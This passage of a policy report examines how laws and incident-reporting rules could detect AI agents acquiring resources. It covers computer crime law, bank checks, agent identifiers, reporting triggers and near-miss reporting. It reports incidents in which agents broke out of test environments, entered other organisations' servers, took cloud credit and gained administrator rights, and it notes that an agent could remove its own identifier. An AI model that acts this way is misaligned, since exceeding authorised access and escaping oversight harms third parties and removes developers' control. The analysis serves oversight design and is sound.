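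Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and the same team wrote and applied the criteria. Some results depended heavily on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category, but the team escalated both because of their combined effects. The team issued only an alert for the coding agent, although they classed it as a loss-of-control case and loss of developer control is supposed to trigger escalation automatically. This may be because nobody had identified who was running the agent.

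None of the ten incidents was mainly about an AI system gaining resources, but the criteria would help with some of the seven situations. An agent that left its test environment and entered a third party's servers could be escalated at once as a loss of control. Cases involving lawful purchases or military operations would still be discarded.

### Other laws that cover part of the gap

Lawmakers could reasonably leave some of these gaps open, because theft and hacking are already crimes, and banks and competition authorities have long experience with people who try to gain money or power secretly. The table shows how far existing laws could help.

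| Law | What it can reach | Who finds out | Would it identify AI as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime law | Break-ins | Police and prosecutors | Only if they can trace the intrusion |
| Breach notices from victims | Exposure of personal data | A regulator and the people affected | Only if the victim knows |
| Bank identity checks | False identities and suspicious payments | The bank and, in confidence, the authorities | Rarely |
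| Merger control | Large takeovers | Competition authorities, usually beforehand | No |
| Share-ownership disclosure | Large stakes in listed companies | The public | No |

Computer crime law depends on a person's criminal intention, so it works well when someone tells an agent to break in but badly when the agent does so on its own. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. In their view, nobody is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Even a successful prosecution would usually come too late to warn anyone.

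Breach notification laws mostly protect personal data, and according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by runaway agents did not expose any. A victim who loses only computing time may not have to notify anyone.

Banks' checks on customers are useful because an agent cannot normally open an account in its own name. It needs one that belongs to a person or company, which gives the authorities someone to question. But if the agent in the online shop example used its laboratory's account, the bank would see a known customer paying a cloud company and would have no reason to ask whether a human had approved the payment.

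Cloud companies could make similar checks. In a 2023 paper, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require these companies to verify their customers, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which lists the paper as related research. Such a rule would help if an agent tried to rent servers under a false name, but not if it used a real customer's stolen password.

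Merger control and share-ownership disclosure cover a lawful build-up of power better than any AI law does. In the United States, an investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose it publicly. The filing shows who bought the shares, but not whether an AI system chose them. Buying chips or signing long-term electricity contracts does not usually count as a takeover, so a laboratory could acquire a great deal of both without notifying a competition authority.

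These laws therefore limit some of the damage from resource acquisition, but people seldom learn through them that an AI system was responsible. That information matters because the remedy depends on who or what took the resource. The victim of a stolen password can change it, and the police can look for a human thief. But if an agent stole the password while doing a routine task, thousands of copies of the same model may be able to do the same thing, and only the developer can fix them all.

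### Better identification of agents

GovAI recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator. This would make all the other laws more useful. If the agents had carried identifiers that a website or bank could check, Hugging Face might have known within minutes whose agents were in its systems. Instead, several days passed before OpenAI recognized them as its own.

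An identifier would work best for careful companies whose agents go further than intended. A criminal with a downloaded model could remove the identifier, and an agent with enough access to its own software might also do so. GovAI also wants rules on which records developers must keep, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did even when nobody identified it at the time.

### Triggers that need no harm

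The most direct remedy is to require reports of certain events, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Lawmakers could start with the theft of model weights, an agent entering someone else's system, and an agent gaining administrator rights inside its developer's systems.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments limited the reporting of weight thefts and losses of control to cases that cause death or bodily injury. Removing that requirement would restore wording the legislature has already considered, which is easier than writing a new rule.

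But a rule about break-ins would not cover the visa applications, the German wiki or the servers that an agent rents through an ordinary account. A wider rule could require a report when an agent obtains money, servers, accounts or a communication channel that its developer had not authorised. This would cover the wiki and the rented servers, but not the visa applications, because the model that filed them obtained none of these things.

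A developer could avoid reporting under the wider rule by giving its agents very broad permission at the start. An agent authorised to "use any lawful service" could rent servers around the world without exceeding its authority. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring developers to record each agent's permissions before it starts work, and by writing the rule to disregard any general permission to use other people's property.

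The US federal government has begun asking for more than the states do. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process. The requirement could cover incidents below California's threshold, but its legal force is doubtful. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

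The strongest objection to wide triggers is that authorities would receive too many reports. OpenAI alone told California about more than 80 losses of control. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors already produce more alerts than human staff can easily check. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Automatic reporting could therefore make serious cases harder to find and still miss many.

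Prompt reports for serious cases and quarterly summaries for minor ones would reduce the problem. A case in which an agent spent $20 on an unauthorised web service should not require the same form as one in which an agent copied a hospital's records.

### Adding related events together

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to add up small technology incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues explain that its thresholds include losses above €100,000 and effects in two or more EU countries. If the same rule applied to AI, the agent that took €2,000 of cloud credit from each of 300 companies would pass the financial threshold with its 51st theft.

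Someone would need to see enough of the thefts to add them up. A developer can do this for agents it runs itself, and a law could reasonably require it to combine all gains by the same model over, say, three months. Only an authority that receives reports from several developers could find a pattern across different companies' models. Even those reports would not be enough in every case. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, and that data from AI companies would not have revealed it.

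When an agent gains authority over decisions, there are no separate incidents to add up. Gomez and colleagues propose a method for continuing harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, that might also work here. It comes from fraud monitoring at financial firms. A bank expects some fraud every month and reacts when losses exceed a level it set in advance. A company could similarly measure what share of its payments an agent approves without human review, and tell a regulator if that share rose sharply. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs agreed definitions and a long record of normal behaviour, neither of which exists yet. The method is worth researching, but lawmakers could not base a workable reporting duty on it today.

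### Near-miss reports

GovAI recommends expanding mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes would cover events relevant to resource acquisition. For example, if a company blocked its agent just before the agent rented a server, the attempt would reveal almost as much about it as a successful rental.

Other industries offer a model. International aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and banks use near-miss data to manage risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* separately assesses whether a country's reporting arrangements cover near misses and early signs of major risks, so a government cannot pass that test merely by collecting reports of harm.

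To encourage reporting, GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection should probably not cover a company that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it. GovAI would also require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that they were made, and share the lessons across the industry.

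Neely sees less need for compulsory reports. He argues that markets often create safety records before governments do, as insurers did when they funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. He thinks Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts because each knew that the other could. He admits that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

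That kind of pressure also depends on the victim noticing the incident. Epoch could have published its own account if Trajectory had stayed silent, but Services Australia could not have done so in the summer of 2026, because it learned that an agent had been inside its portal only from OpenAI's email.
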